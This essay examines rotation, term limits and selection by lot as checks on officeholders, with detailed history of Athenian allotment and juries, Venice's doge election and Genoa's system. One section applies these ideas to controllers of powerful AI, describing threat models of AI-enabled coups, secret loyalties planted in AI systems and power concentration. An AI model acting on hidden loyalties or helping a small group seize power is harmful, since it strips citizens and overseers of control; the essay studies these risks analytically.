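# Rotation, term limits and selection by lot as checks on people who hold power

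## Rules that limit trust in any one person, and why powerful AI raises the question

Rotation in office, term limits and selection by lot make an institution depend less on the honesty of any one person. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices by lot, and many constitutions today cap the number of terms a president may serve. All three rules rest on the assumption that some people who hold power will be bad or will turn bad, and that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand.

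A city official who decides which firm gets each building contract can take bribes or steer work to relatives. The city can try to prevent this by checking candidates' finances, calling their former employers and hiring the one who seems honest. Or it can arrange the job in a way that limits the damage a dishonest official can do. For example, it could bar anyone from holding the post for more than four years, or have several officials share the work and assign contracts to them at random, so that a builder does not know whom to bribe.

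Most institutions combine careful choice of officials with limits on the job itself. If a city relies only on careful choice and misjudges someone, it has no other safeguard. A limit on the job applies even when the city has misjudged, but it also forces good officials to leave after four years, often just when they have learned the work.

### The terms

*Vetting*, or screening, means judging individuals before or during service to keep unfit people out of a post. For example, an investigator may read an applicant's bank records before the applicant is allowed to see secret files. A *structural check* is a rule that limits what the holder of a post can do, whoever that person is. Rotation, term limits, selection by lot and staggered terms are structural checks.

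*Rotation* moves people between posts on a schedule or at random. For example, a tax authority might send each inspector to a new district every three years. A *term limit* caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold an office. The US Constitution, for example, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Older American writing uses "rotation in office" for both. An inspector who is rotated keeps a career and a similar job elsewhere, while a president who reaches the term limit has to give up the office.

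*Selection by lot*, also known as sortition, fills a post by random draw from a *pool*, the set of people whose names can come up. Many courts select jurors this way, using the electoral roll as the pool. Whoever chooses the pool has a good deal of power over the result, because if it contains only one family's friends, even a fair draw will give the post to one of them.

*Staggered terms* end at different times, so only part of a body changes at once. About a third of US Senate seats come up for election every two years, so a party that sweeps one election still has to work with senators whose terms have not ended.

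### Three ways a holder goes bad

The contracts official may have been corrupt before getting the job. An honest official may become corrupt through temptation, flattery or the gradual discovery that nobody checks. An outsider can also capture the official. A builder who spends years buying lunches and doing small favours, and gives the official's son a summer job, may never have to offer a bribe.

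Vetting is meant to keep dishonest people from taking office. It does much less about people who become dishonest once in office, because the evidence on a candidate comes from before the job, although repeated checks during service help somewhat. Selection by lot also acts before anyone takes office. Someone who wants the post for bad reasons cannot win it by campaigning or charm, and has the same chance as everyone else in the pool. A lot can still pick dishonest people, but over many draws it limits their share of the selections to roughly their share of the pool.

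Term limits guard against the risk that people change for the worse while in office. They assume that power takes time to corrupt people, and that it also takes time to achieve *entrenchment*, the ability of a person or group in power to stay in control against the wishes of those entitled to replace them. Term limits also create a problem called the *last-term effect*. Officials who cannot be re-elected may behave differently because voters can no longer reward good work or punish bad.

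Rotation is the natural defense against capture. The builder bought lunches to gain influence with one official, and that effort is lost when the official is transferred. Random assignment gives more protection, because the builder cannot know in advance which official to cultivate. A patient outsider can still look for people who do not rotate, such as the permanent staff or the person who runs the draw.

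Staggered terms guard against factions more than against individuals. They prevent a single election, or a single appointing president, from filling a whole body with bad choices at once. But staggering also protects a body that has already gone bad, because replacing its members takes several rounds of elections or appointments.

### Harm that builds up and harm done at once

An official who skims a little from every contract does harm in proportion to their time in post, so a shorter term limits how much any one corrupt official can take. Shorter terms alone do not lower the average level of corruption, since the next official may be corrupt too. They do lower it when corruption grows with years in the job, as happens when officials change for the worse or outsiders capture them.

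In other posts, one person can do disastrous harm within hours, for example by selling the names of a country's informants, launching a missile or sending troops to close a parliament. A four-year term limit does not prevent harm that someone can do in their first week. Frequent turnover may even increase the risk, because more people hold the post and each has the chance to misuse it.

The useful checks on acts of this kind limit what one person can do alone. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes three safeguards that nuclear states have used. They authenticate orders cryptographically, so that forces act only on genuine ones. They limit how much of the force any one point of command can reach. They also check the orders, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.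 Torges adds that commanders welcome the first two safeguards, which protect their control, but often resist the third, which constrains them and usually needs their consent.

An officeholder can use the powers of the office to abolish its term limit, which turns a brief abuse into a permanent one. Every term limit therefore depends on other people being able to enforce it. A court has to rule against the officeholder, and officials and soldiers have to carry out the ruling and ignore the officeholder's orders.

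### What changes with powerful AI

A *controller* is a person or body with the practical power to direct, retrain, deploy or stop an AI system. The chief executive of an AI company, a board or a government minister may be one. If the system is capable enough, the controller's post is like the contracts official's but with far more at stake, which raises the question of whether the old rules would work there. Two arguments make that question harder than it looks, one about what great power would do to the controller and one about the people who would normally stop a controller who abused that power.

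Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-time writer on AI safety, made the first argument in two short posts from December 2018, listed on the forum LessWrong under the heading *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail badly on others, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He argued that even AI that does what its users intend could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development would not keep up. It could offer them options they cannot resist, as video games and social media already do to a lesser degree. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even while trying to help the person who asked for them.

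Dai's other worry was deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AI systems, their owners have reason to use them to shift other people's values to suit themselves. The attacker has the easier task, because it is easy to check whether the target's values have shifted as intended. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to teach a machine to do that. In the terms used above, Dai was describing change in office and capture, but faster and stronger than a builder could achieve by buying lunches.

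If Dai is right, vetting a potential controller has a basic weakness, because an investigator can only examine how the candidate behaved with ordinary power and under ordinary pressure. Structural checks do not require predicting how the candidate will behave with far more power. But if nearly everyone goes wrong with that much power, a successor will too, and replacing the holder every few years achieves little unless the damage takes longer than a term to set in. Putting less power in one post would still help. Dai instead suggested designing AI to depend less on the soundness of the actual people it serves.

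The most serious objection is that this argument rests on an analogy that may be weak. Readers who replied to Dai at the time pointed out that people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Explicit reasoning has also worked fairly well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it has learned. Dai granted that instinct and reasoning check each other, but answered that wishful thinking can bias both in the same direction, and that a defence which mostly works against human persuaders may not hold against much stronger ones. Neither side had measurements, and Dai later called for empirical work on how large the problem is. Even if the analogy is weak, good conduct in an ordinary job is thin evidence about conduct with extraordinary power, which is enough to matter for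 the choice of rules.

The second argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to keep the ministries running, and others had to stand aside. Any of them could refuse, and the prospect of refusal has stopped many attempts before they began. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts would remove the need for their cooperation. A very small group, perhaps one person, could then seize power even in an established democracy. The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly have AI workforces built to be loyal to them personally, someone could plant secret loyalties in AI systems that testing does not find,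 or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

Hadshar's later profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders of undertakings on that scale have had to persuade their workers that the aim was good, or at least tolerable. Leaders also depend on civil servants, as they do on soldiers. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes bureaucrats who stall, leak and refuse as a long-standing protection for democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out unless democracies build new legal defences. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed human participation, so ordinary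 competition could erode people's influence without any plot. Rules about who holds office would do little to prevent this, because it could happen without a corrupt officeholder.

The coup argument is a particular problem for term limits. A president who stays past the last permitted day needs obedient guards, and clerks who will process the decrees. If machines do both jobs and obey the president, the limit is still in the constitution but nobody can enforce it. The limit also fails if someone who controls an AI system leaves on time but secretly keeps some control of it. A term limit works on such a controller only if there is a real *handover*, the transfer of all the controller's powers to a successor. Designers could try to restore the check that human guards and clerks provided by building military AI that refuses illegal orders, but much would then depend on who trains it.

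The strongest doubt about the argument is that automation may only shift a ruler's dependence from subordinates to engineers and foreign suppliers. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, accepts that autocrats want to replace unreliable subordinates with machines and that some have started. But AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected the emperors and later auctioned the empire. During a revolt, the engineers could let alerts arrive a few hours late, and no one in the palace would know why. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best systems from abroad, and the supplier can withdraw them. In June 2026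 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the controls ended on June 30.

Some evidence suggests that human subordinates can still resist. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records across more than 150 official databases and linked 8,700 officials to embezzlement or favours for relatives. According to Gunitsky, it probably worked too well, and in 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

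The strength of this objection to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar depends on how long AI systems will require human engineers. Gunitsky claims only that they will for the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expected full autonomy soon. Even before then, the coup argument can hold if a plot still requires some accomplices, because a plot that requires twenty engineers is easier to keep quiet than one that requires twenty colonels and their battalions. The objection does show that the engineers' posts need protecting too, and rotation suits those posts badly. After February 2022, when IT specialists began to flee Russia, the Kremlin offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. It could not train replacements quickly or know in advance which workers it would need.

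Other people's use of AI may also make it harder for one person to concentrate power. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI has become a tool of repression but also helps citizens to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. 80,000 Hours lists several other forces that could keep power spread out, including strong commercial competition and no single developer pulling far ahead.

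In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The total deserves little weight because it combines gut estimates with a simple model that is also built on gut estimates. Most of the estimated risk comes from scenarios involving a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Scenarios that involve only a company's leader come to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. On this view, limits on presidents and prime ministers matter at least as much as the rules in an AI company's own charter.

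## Athens: most offices filled by lot for one year

For most of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens chose most of its officials by lot for one-year terms and, with few exceptions, did not let them hold the same post again. The fullest description is in *The Athenian Constitution*, a treatise of about 330 BC by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils. Only adult men of citizen birth could take part, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. At least 30,000 men were eligible, according to Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*.

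Any adult male citizen could attend the Assembly, which met about forty times a year and decided on war, taxes and public spending. Officials carried out its decisions. Headlam, in *Election by Lot at Athens* (1891), compared them to the clerks of a king who rules for himself, and argued that this was why Athens chose them by lot. In his view, an Assembly that meant to rule could not tolerate strong officials, and elections tend to produce them by favouring birth, money and ability. Reginald Macan, who reviewed the book in 1892, picked out two purposes of the lot: to form bodies that represented the whole people, and to secure rotation in office. Equality by Lot (2020), a blog about sortition, argues that the first purpose is more Macan's idea than Headlam's.

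Headlam disputed other scholars' view that the lot was a way of letting the gods choose. He argued that Athenian orators, who would use any argument that might work, never called the lot sacred in the speeches that survive. Demont, however, traces the practice to religious and aristocratic customs, such as drawing a champion from a small group of the best warriors. He thinks the lot became democratic only as the Athenians widened the group from which they drew.

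### The Council and the boards

The Council of 500 handled daily business, prepared the Assembly's agenda, watched over public money and supervised the other officials. Each of the ten tribes supplied fifty councillors by lot. A tribe was an artificial grouping of villages and city districts, called demes, from different parts of the territory, which meant that many of the fifty had never met. Each group of fifty served as the standing committee for 35 or 36 days. Every day the committee chose a new president by lot, who kept the state seal and the keys to the treasures and records for one night and one day. Nobody could be president twice. The official year had 354 days, so about seven in ten councillors served as president.

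A man could serve on the Council at most twice in his life and hold any other civilian office only once. The two-term limit on Council service alone required at least 250 newcomers in an average year. Headlam found only one man who had served twice in the few membership lists he could compare.

Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, estimates that Athens had about 700 magistrates, not counting the councillors. Earlier historians had settled on about 350, mainly by counting the posts that Aristotle describes. Hansen found at least ninety more in inscriptions and speeches. He concluded that Aristotle's list is incomplete and that the total of 700 Aristotle gives for the fifth century is probably right.

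Most magistrates sat on boards of ten, with one man from each tribe. The job of the contracts official described earlier was shared by ten Commissioners for Public Contracts, who leased out the mines and the right to collect taxes, with the Council present. Headlam thought such arrangements made fraud difficult, because it needs time and accomplices. An official who stays for years learns how to profit from the post, and people who hope to share the profit will help to elect a man who suits them. A one-year term and selection by lot removed both opportunities. Colleagues chosen by lot also had little time to learn whether they could safely steal together.

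Headlam admitted that many Athenians made a little money out of public service, but he knew of no case in which official fraud had seriously hurt the city. But the surviving court speeches are full of accusations. Frequent trials may mean that officials stole a great deal or that they seldom got away with it. Headlam preferred the second explanation, though too little evidence survives to decide between them.

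The draw was easiest to corrupt where the pool was small. Some demes sold the posts allotted to them, so the Athenians moved the draw for those posts to the whole tribe, though the demes continued to choose councillors and dockyard guards. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, notes an accusation that the politician Demosthenes paid men of his own deme not to put their names forward for the Council. Headlam attributed such accusations to an opponent's annoyance. But in the surviving lists he found three pairs of close relatives who sat on the Council together, which he thought could hardly be a coincidence.

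### Drawing a jury

The Athenians took their greatest precautions with juries, which tried private disputes, political cases and officials accused of misconduct. A jury usually had 500 members, or 201 or 401 in private suits. Jurors came from a pool of 6,000 citizens over thirty, who were drawn by lot each year. Their large size was part of the protection, since Aristotle thought small bodies were easier to corrupt with money or influence.

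Size was not enough. Anytus, a general on trial for losing the stronghold of Pylos, escaped by bribing the jury, and Aristotle names him as the first to do so. *Praxagora’s Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a conference paper that reconstructs the history partly from Athenian comedy, argues that jurors once sat in the same court for long periods, so a briber knew where to find them. After the Athenians began to assign courts at random, some jurors obtained several identity tags to improve their chances of sitting, or of reaching a case in which someone was offering money. By about 330 BC the procedure had grown to this:

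1. A man who wanted to serve that day went to his tribe's entrance with a ticket. It bore his name, his father's name, his deme and one of ten letters, which divided the jurors of each tribe into ten roughly equal sections. He dropped the ticket into the chest for his letter.
2. An attendant shook the chests, and one of the archons, the senior civilian magistrates, drew a ticket from each. The owner of that ticket had to hang up all the others from his chest. Aristotle explains that a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the result.
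3. The tickets went into the *kleroterion*, an upright stone slab with columns of slots, one column for each letter. Each tribe had two slabs with five columns apiece, so every horizontal row held five tickets. The archon filled a tube with black and white dice, which came out one at a time, and each die decided the fate of one row. White meant that all five men served, and black sent all five home. To take fifty men from a slab with twenty full rows, he would have used ten white dice and ten black.
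4. Each man selected then drew a counter with the letter of a court on it and showed it to the archon, who dropped his ticket into that court's chest. An attendant gave him a staff in the court's colour. The beam over the court's door had the same colour, so he could not slip into a different court unnoticed.
5. Only when the courts were full did officials draw lots to decide which magistrate would preside in which court. Inside, further draws picked the men who ran the water clock and counted the votes.

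Scholars long took *kleroterion* to mean a room. The American archaeologist Sterling Dow found the word on slotted marble blocks and realised, as Demont recounts, that it named the machine for drawing lots. The dice used in the machine were probably small balls, according to DFG 3D-Viewer's *Kleroterion Rekonstruktionsbericht* (2023).

Nobody could know who would hear a case until the morning of the trial, and a major public case took up the court's whole day. Bribing jurors in advance was therefore mostly a waste of money. If all 6,000 men were in the draw, each had at most one chance in twelve of sitting on a particular jury of 500. A briber also could not check how a juror voted. Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He covered the stems with his fingers and dropped the ballot he wanted counted into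 one urn and the other ballot into a second urn.

### Checks before, during and after a year in office

A man chosen by lot had to pass the *dokimasia*, an examination in court, before he could take office. Archons were also examined by the Council. The examiners asked an archon who his father and grandfathers were, where his family tomb and household shrines stood, whether he treated his parents well, whether he paid his taxes and whether he had served on the required campaigns. Witnesses confirmed the answers, and anyone present could accuse him. Even if nobody did, the whole court had to vote, in case a dishonest candidate had got rid of his accusers.

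None of the questions tested whether he could do the job. Headlam compares the dokimasia to the birth certificate that a school asks of a scholarship candidate, and points out that elected officials had to pass it too. Even the question about parents fits this reading, because mistreating them was a legal offence. In the fourth century, speakers tried to turn these hearings into trials of a man's whole life, which Headlam regarded as an abuse. They succeeded in keeping out some men suspected of favouring oligarchy, the rule of a few. But the hearings mainly caught the ineligible and the unpopular.

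Ten times a year the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duty. Any citizen could also bring a charge against a magistrate before the Council, with an appeal to a jury. The handling of public money was unusually open. The ten Receivers-General took in payments in the Council chamber and divided the money among the magistrates. The next day they read out how they had divided it and asked whether anyone knew of wrongdoing.

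At the end of the year, everyone who had held an office underwent an audit, the *euthynai*. He handed his accounts to ten auditors, themselves chosen by lot, who brought them before a jury. A man convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes had to repay ten times the sum. Even after an official passed the audit, any citizen had three days to bring a further complaint to an examiner who sat at a fixed place during market hours. A corrupt official could not avoid the audit by staying in office, because his term ended after a year and another board judged his conduct.

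This severity could harm innocent officials. Headlam mentions a story from the orator Antiphon about the treasurers who managed the money of Athens's allies. In the story, the Athenians one year executed all but one of them for theft, and afterwards discovered that they were innocent.

### Why the Athenians elected their generals

Athenians elected all their military officers, including the ten generals, and a general could serve any number of times. By the later fourth century they also elected the treasurer of the military fund, the commissioners of the festival fund and the superintendent of the city's springs. Headlam found no elected finance officials in the fifth century, and thought a chief treasurer first appeared around 352 BC. The Athenians also elected ambassadors, and usually the commissioners of large building projects.

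Headlam explains that some jobs were not filled by lot because an incompetent man in them was more dangerous than one who was too powerful. Aristotle likewise says in his *Politics* that a democracy fills by lot every office except those that need experience and skill. The Athenians thus accepted that skill mattered, but thought that few posts required much of it.

For the few posts they filled by election, the Athenians accepted a narrower group of officeholders. Taylor compared the elected generals with the temple treasurers, whom the Athenians chose by lot. Both offices drew mainly on the rich, so a difference between them was more likely to reflect the method of selection. Of 111 generals whose home deme is known, 41 came from in or near the city, compared with the 28 that population alone would predict. Of 250 treasurers, 67 came from that area, compared with a predicted 63. Taylor allows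 that the generals' personal fame and repeated terms may explain part of the gap.

Elected generals also had to answer to the people. A general who lost the Assembly's regular vote of confidence went before a jury. According to Aristotle, the Athenians condemned all ten generals in a single vote after winning the sea battle of Arginusae in 406 BC, although some of the ten had not fought there. Headlam found it remarkable that the generals never became independent of the Assembly.

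The most influential men did not need to hold office. A good speaker could guide the Assembly for years, and no rule limited how long. Bribers seem to have targeted these speakers. Taylor finds hardly any evidence that Athenians bribed voters at elections, but frequent accusations that politicians took money to speak in the Assembly or propose decrees.

### The pilot objection

Socrates said it was foolish to choose the city's rulers by lot, since nobody would trust a ship's pilot, a carpenter or a musician chosen that way, and a bad magistrate can do more harm than a bad musician. Headlam observes that the surviving critics of the lot were all opponents of democracy. Their politics may explain why they disliked the lot, but that does not refute Socrates' argument.

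An Athenian magistrate chosen by lot was usually one of ten, served for a year and carried out instructions from an Assembly that could change them at its next meeting. Few officials therefore resembled a pilot, who steers alone and can sink the ship with one mistake. Suppose that one citizen in five was unfit for office. A post held by one man would go to an unfit man 20% of the time, but a random board of ten would have an unfit majority less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the board acts by majority. If any member could do the damage alone, a board of ten would be worse than a single official, because it would have an 89% chance of including at least one unfit man.

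The reply therefore works only for posts that can be split, and the Athenians seem to have recognized this, because they elected their fleet commanders. Splitting the other posts also had drawbacks. Fifth-century Athens had no finance minister, and nobody was officially responsible for telling the Assembly how much money it needed. The courts had no trained judges and set no precedents. Public slaves and contractors did much of the practical work while the annual boards inspected it, so some of the know-how stayed with people who did not rotate. Headlam judged that Athens was still better run than any other ancient city, but he gave no figures.

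### The coups of 411 and 404 BC

Twice within eight years a small group overthrew the democracy. The first coup followed the destruction of an Athenian expedition to Sicily. Its supporters persuaded the Assembly that the king of Persia was more likely to become an ally if Athens were an oligarchy. The Assembly elected a commission to propose reforms. The commission first abolished prosecutions for illegal proposals, which had protected the democracy, and made trying to bring one punishable by death. It then ended pay for most offices and promised power to 5,000 citizens, but in practice 400 men took over the Council house and governed with ten officers who had full powers. They dismissed the Council, whose members had been chosen by lot, a month before its year ended. Their rule lasted about four months, until a naval defeat and the revolt of Euboea, the island that supplied much of the city's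 food, turned the people against them.

In 404 BC Athens lost its long war with Sparta. The Spartan commander Lysander backed the oligarchs, and a frightened Assembly voted to hand power to thirty men. The Thirty kept a Council of 500, but filled it and the other offices from a thousand preselected candidates. They broke the power of the juries, disarmed everyone outside a list of 3,000 citizens and brought in a Spartan garrison of about 700. In a short time they killed at least 1,500 people.

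The lot and the one-year term had kept ordinary magistrates weak, and neither coup began with an official who refused to leave at the end of his year. But these checks did not protect against prominent politicians who could win over or frighten the Assembly, or against a foreign army. Once the plotters controlled the Assembly, they could repeal the checks by an apparently lawful vote.

The oligarchs of 411 BC planned to keep the lot and short terms. Under their draft constitution, four councils would govern for a year each, in an order decided by lot, and no one could hold most offices more than once. Only those on the list of 5,000 would have been eligible. Random draws and short terms can stop one member of a ruling group from dominating the others while the group as a whole stays in power. A draw from approved candidates could work the same way in Florence.

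The Thirty fell because other Athenians fought them. Exiles seized a fort outside the city and defeated the Thirty's troops, and the party in the city then deposed them. The ten men who replaced them asked Sparta for help instead of making peace. They lost control as the population sided with the exiles. The restored democracy again filled its offices by lot.

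## Venice: lots and votes in the election of the doge

The doge, the head of the Republic of Venice, held office for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venetian nobles chose him in ten rounds of lot-drawing and voting. The Athenians had drawn lots for posts that ten men could share and had elected their generals. The Venetians used both methods to fill a single post, and they gave its holder very little power to act alone.

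The voters were the members of the Great Council aged thirty or over. The council had about 480 members in 1268 and later more than 2,000. By 1300 the city had about 160,000 people, according to *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998).

### The ten rounds

| Round | Method | Chosen | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 men | – |
| 2 | Lot, from the 30 | 9 men | – |
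| 3 | Vote by the 9 | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot, from the 40 | 12 men | – |
| 5 | Vote by the 12 | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot, from the 25 | 9 men | – |
| 7 | Vote by the 9 | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot, from the 45 | 11 men | – |
| 9 | Vote by the 11 | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote by the 41 | the doge | 25 of 41 |

No two members of a family could sit in the same group. A nominee's relatives could not vote on him either (Molinari 2018, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*). Each nominee needed separate approval, and an elector could approve as many as he liked.

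A chronicle reprinted in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the election of Lorenzo Tiepolo in 1268. Every councillor took a small wax ball, and thirty of the balls contained a slip of parchment with the word "Lector". From the fourth round on, an eleven-year-old boy drew a ball from a hat for each man in turn. The chronicle has eight of the twelve agreeing in round 5, while modern accounts have nine.

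An earlier procedure, used in 1178, was much easier to corrupt. The voters elected four men, who named forty electors. Each elector needed the approval of three of the four, so anyone who won over three men could choose the whole electoral college.

### What a briber could buy

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, worked out how well the ten rounds resisted bribery. They assumed that there were two factions, each with its own candidate, and that members always backed their own side. If neither faction had enough votes to name the next group alone, the two would divide the places in proportion to their strength.

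On these assumptions, the outcome depends largely on the nine men drawn in round 2. A faction with seven of the nine can fill all forty places in the next group with its own members, and every later draw will then pick more of them. A faction with two or fewer loses, because its opponents have at least seven. With three to six, it has to bargain, and either side can hold up the election. In an electorate of 480, bargaining became more likely than not once the smaller faction had 138 members, about 29%. Even a minority that lost could use its position to win concessions. In practice, no election of a doge ever stalled.

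Now suppose that an attacker has bought a share *q* of a large electorate. His chance of success is

P = Σ aᵢ · C(9, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 9.

Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* men out of nine, so everything after aᵢ is the chance that exactly *i* of the nine are his. The factor aᵢ is the chance that his candidate wins from that position, which Mowbray and Gollmann calculated by following the remaining rounds. For an attacker who has bought a third of the voters, the sum works out as follows:

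| Bought men among the nine | Chance of this draw | Chance of winning from here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 37.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 20% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 20.5% | 39% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 61% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 80% | 2.7% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% |

The products add up to about 23%. We can repeat the calculation for other shares to compare the Venetian procedure with two simpler rules: a simple majority vote of the whole electorate, and a lottery in which everyone writes down a name and one slip is drawn at random to choose the winner.

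| Share of voters bought | Simple majority | One slip drawn | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| One third | 0% | 33% | 23% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 100% | 67% | 77% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 99% |

The procedure treats both sides alike, so any chance it gives a minority comes at the majority's expense. If an attacker has bought two thirds of the voters, the honest third still has a 23% chance of defeating him, but an attacker who has bought only one third has the same chance of winning. The lots therefore improve on a simple majority vote only when the attacker has bought more than half the voters. When he has bought fewer, they do harm by giving him a chance he would not have under majority vote.

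Mowbray and Gollmann were thinking of computer networks, where one security flaw can give an attacker control of most of the machines at once. Buying half of a large council costs more and is harder to hide, so a simple majority vote may be safer for a council. Small chances also add up over many elections, so a faction that held a third of the votes through all 75 elections under this procedure could have expected to win about 17 of them.

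The lots seem a better safeguard against bribery than a fixed electoral college whose members everyone knows in advance. To control a fixed college of 41, a briber needs only 25 men. Under the Venetian procedure, he could have bribed 48 of the 480 voters and still had only about a 1% chance of controlling the election, because he had to pay them before he knew which of them would matter.

Molinari studied a simpler version with one draw and one vote. She proved that a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the electorate, and that requiring more approvals brings the chance closer to that share. She also argues that the draw makes bribery less tempting because each extra vote only slightly improves a faction's odds. By contrast, when everyone votes and the winner needs a large majority, a few extra votes can take a faction from no influence to a veto.

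The procedure also rewarded broad support. If a winning candidate divided a fixed sum among his supporters, each supporter's expected share would be largest in a faction of 357 out of 480. Under simple majority voting, it would be largest in a faction with barely more than half the votes, so members would have a reason to keep others out.

### The last vote and the draw

Coggins and Perali focused on the final requirement of 25 votes out of 41. With three or more candidates, majority preferences can form a circle: most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff had proved that requiring a large enough majority, never more than 64%, prevents these circles if voters' preferences are similar enough. Coggins and Perali found that the Venetian requirement agrees with this result, and argue that the requirement helped keep Venice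 stable for centuries. Whether the theorem applies depends on how preferences were spread among the nobles, which nobody recorded. It also covers only the last round and does not explain the first nine.

Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that the easiest way to cheat was to control the person who drew the lots. By their account, a noble originally drew them, and in 1328 the Venetians gave the job to a boy called the *balotino*, although the chronicle describes a child drawing lots in 1268. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council prayed in St Mark's and took the first boy he saw afterwards. Since everyone knew the time and place, a faction could have trained a boy to draw in its favour and sent him there at the right moment, though Mowbray and Gollmann do not report that anyone did. They suggest that several nobles should have chosen the meeting place at the last minute, and that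 others should have been allowed to object to a boy who seemed biased.

Most of the rounds made little difference to the result. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version in which nine men chosen by lot elect 45. This happens three times, and the last 45 choose the doge. A minority's chance of winning is within a tenth of a percentage point of its chance under the original procedure. They suspect that the Venetians kept the longer procedure as "security theatre", Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safe without making them safer. Over many rounds, the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner, when feuds between noble factions were tearing other Italian cities apart. This is a guess about motives, though a sixteenth-century engraving of the Palm Sunday parade shows the balotino prominently, apparently in a special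 costume.

### Genoa's elaborate system

Genoa, another maritime republic, adopted an equally complicated system in 1528 to end the feud between its older and newer noble families. Molinari used the city's registers of nobles to calculate how it would have worked (*Much ado about nothing*, 2023). The reformers formally abolished the two factions and sorted all the families into 28 clans. Each year a draw filled the 400 seats of the great council, with about the same number from each clan. The council then elected the doge, who now served for two years, and the eight governors who ruled with him.

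The new nobles made up 53% of the 1,500 to 2,000 men on the registers. Molinari estimates that they had at least a 95% chance of a majority in the council, and a simple majority was enough to elect the doge and the governors. Selection by lot did little to help the old nobles because so many men were drawn. A random draw of 400 from 2,000 closely matches the make-up of the pool, so a group with slightly more than half the names will nearly always get more than half the seats. If Genoa had drawn nine men instead, the old nobles would have had a majority among them about 43% of the time.

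Giving each clan equal seats made the imbalance slightly worse, because the largest clans belonged to old families while five clans consisted entirely of new nobles. Genoa also staggered the governors' terms, with two seats coming up every six months. But the new nobles were likely to control each year's council, and Molinari puts their chance of holding all eight seats at 91% or more.

These figures assume that every noble voted with his faction. The Genoese avoided that outcome by returning to an unwritten rule that old and new nobles should alternate as doge and that each pair of governors should include one of each. The few times they broke the rule, political turmoil followed. After more revolts, they gave up the system of 28 clans in 1576 and introduced new voting rules, which lasted until 1797. Genoa's history also makes it harder to attribute Venice's stability to its voting procedure.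 Genoese clans were stronger and less willing to cooperate, so forcing them to bargain as the Venetians did might have led to fighting.

### A ruler bound by his oath

Before taking office, a doge swore an oath, the *promissione ducale*, that listed what he could and could not do. Giovanni Florio (Ateneo Veneto, 2025) describes how the nobles kept tightening it. Whenever a doge died, the Great Council elected five "correctors" to propose changes before the next election. There was then no doge in office to resist the changes, and the next one had to swear to whatever the council had approved.

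After the controversial reign of Agostino Barbarigo, the correctors of 1501 proposed a fine of 1,000 ducats for any doge who left the lagoon without permission. They also strengthened the bans on accepting gifts and on interfering in elections to other offices. New officials would investigate each doge after his death and punish breaches of his oath at his heirs' expense. The doge also had to swear a further oath each year before the Council of Ten, the republic's highest criminal court.

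The nobles sometimes relaxed these rules, usually in wartime, and tightened them again later. Francesco Morosini was commanding the fleet in Greece when they elected him doge in 1688, and he went back to the war in 1693. After he died the following year, the Great Council barred future doges from holding the supreme naval command. Florio sees the ban as a response to the danger of combining the highest military and civilian posts.

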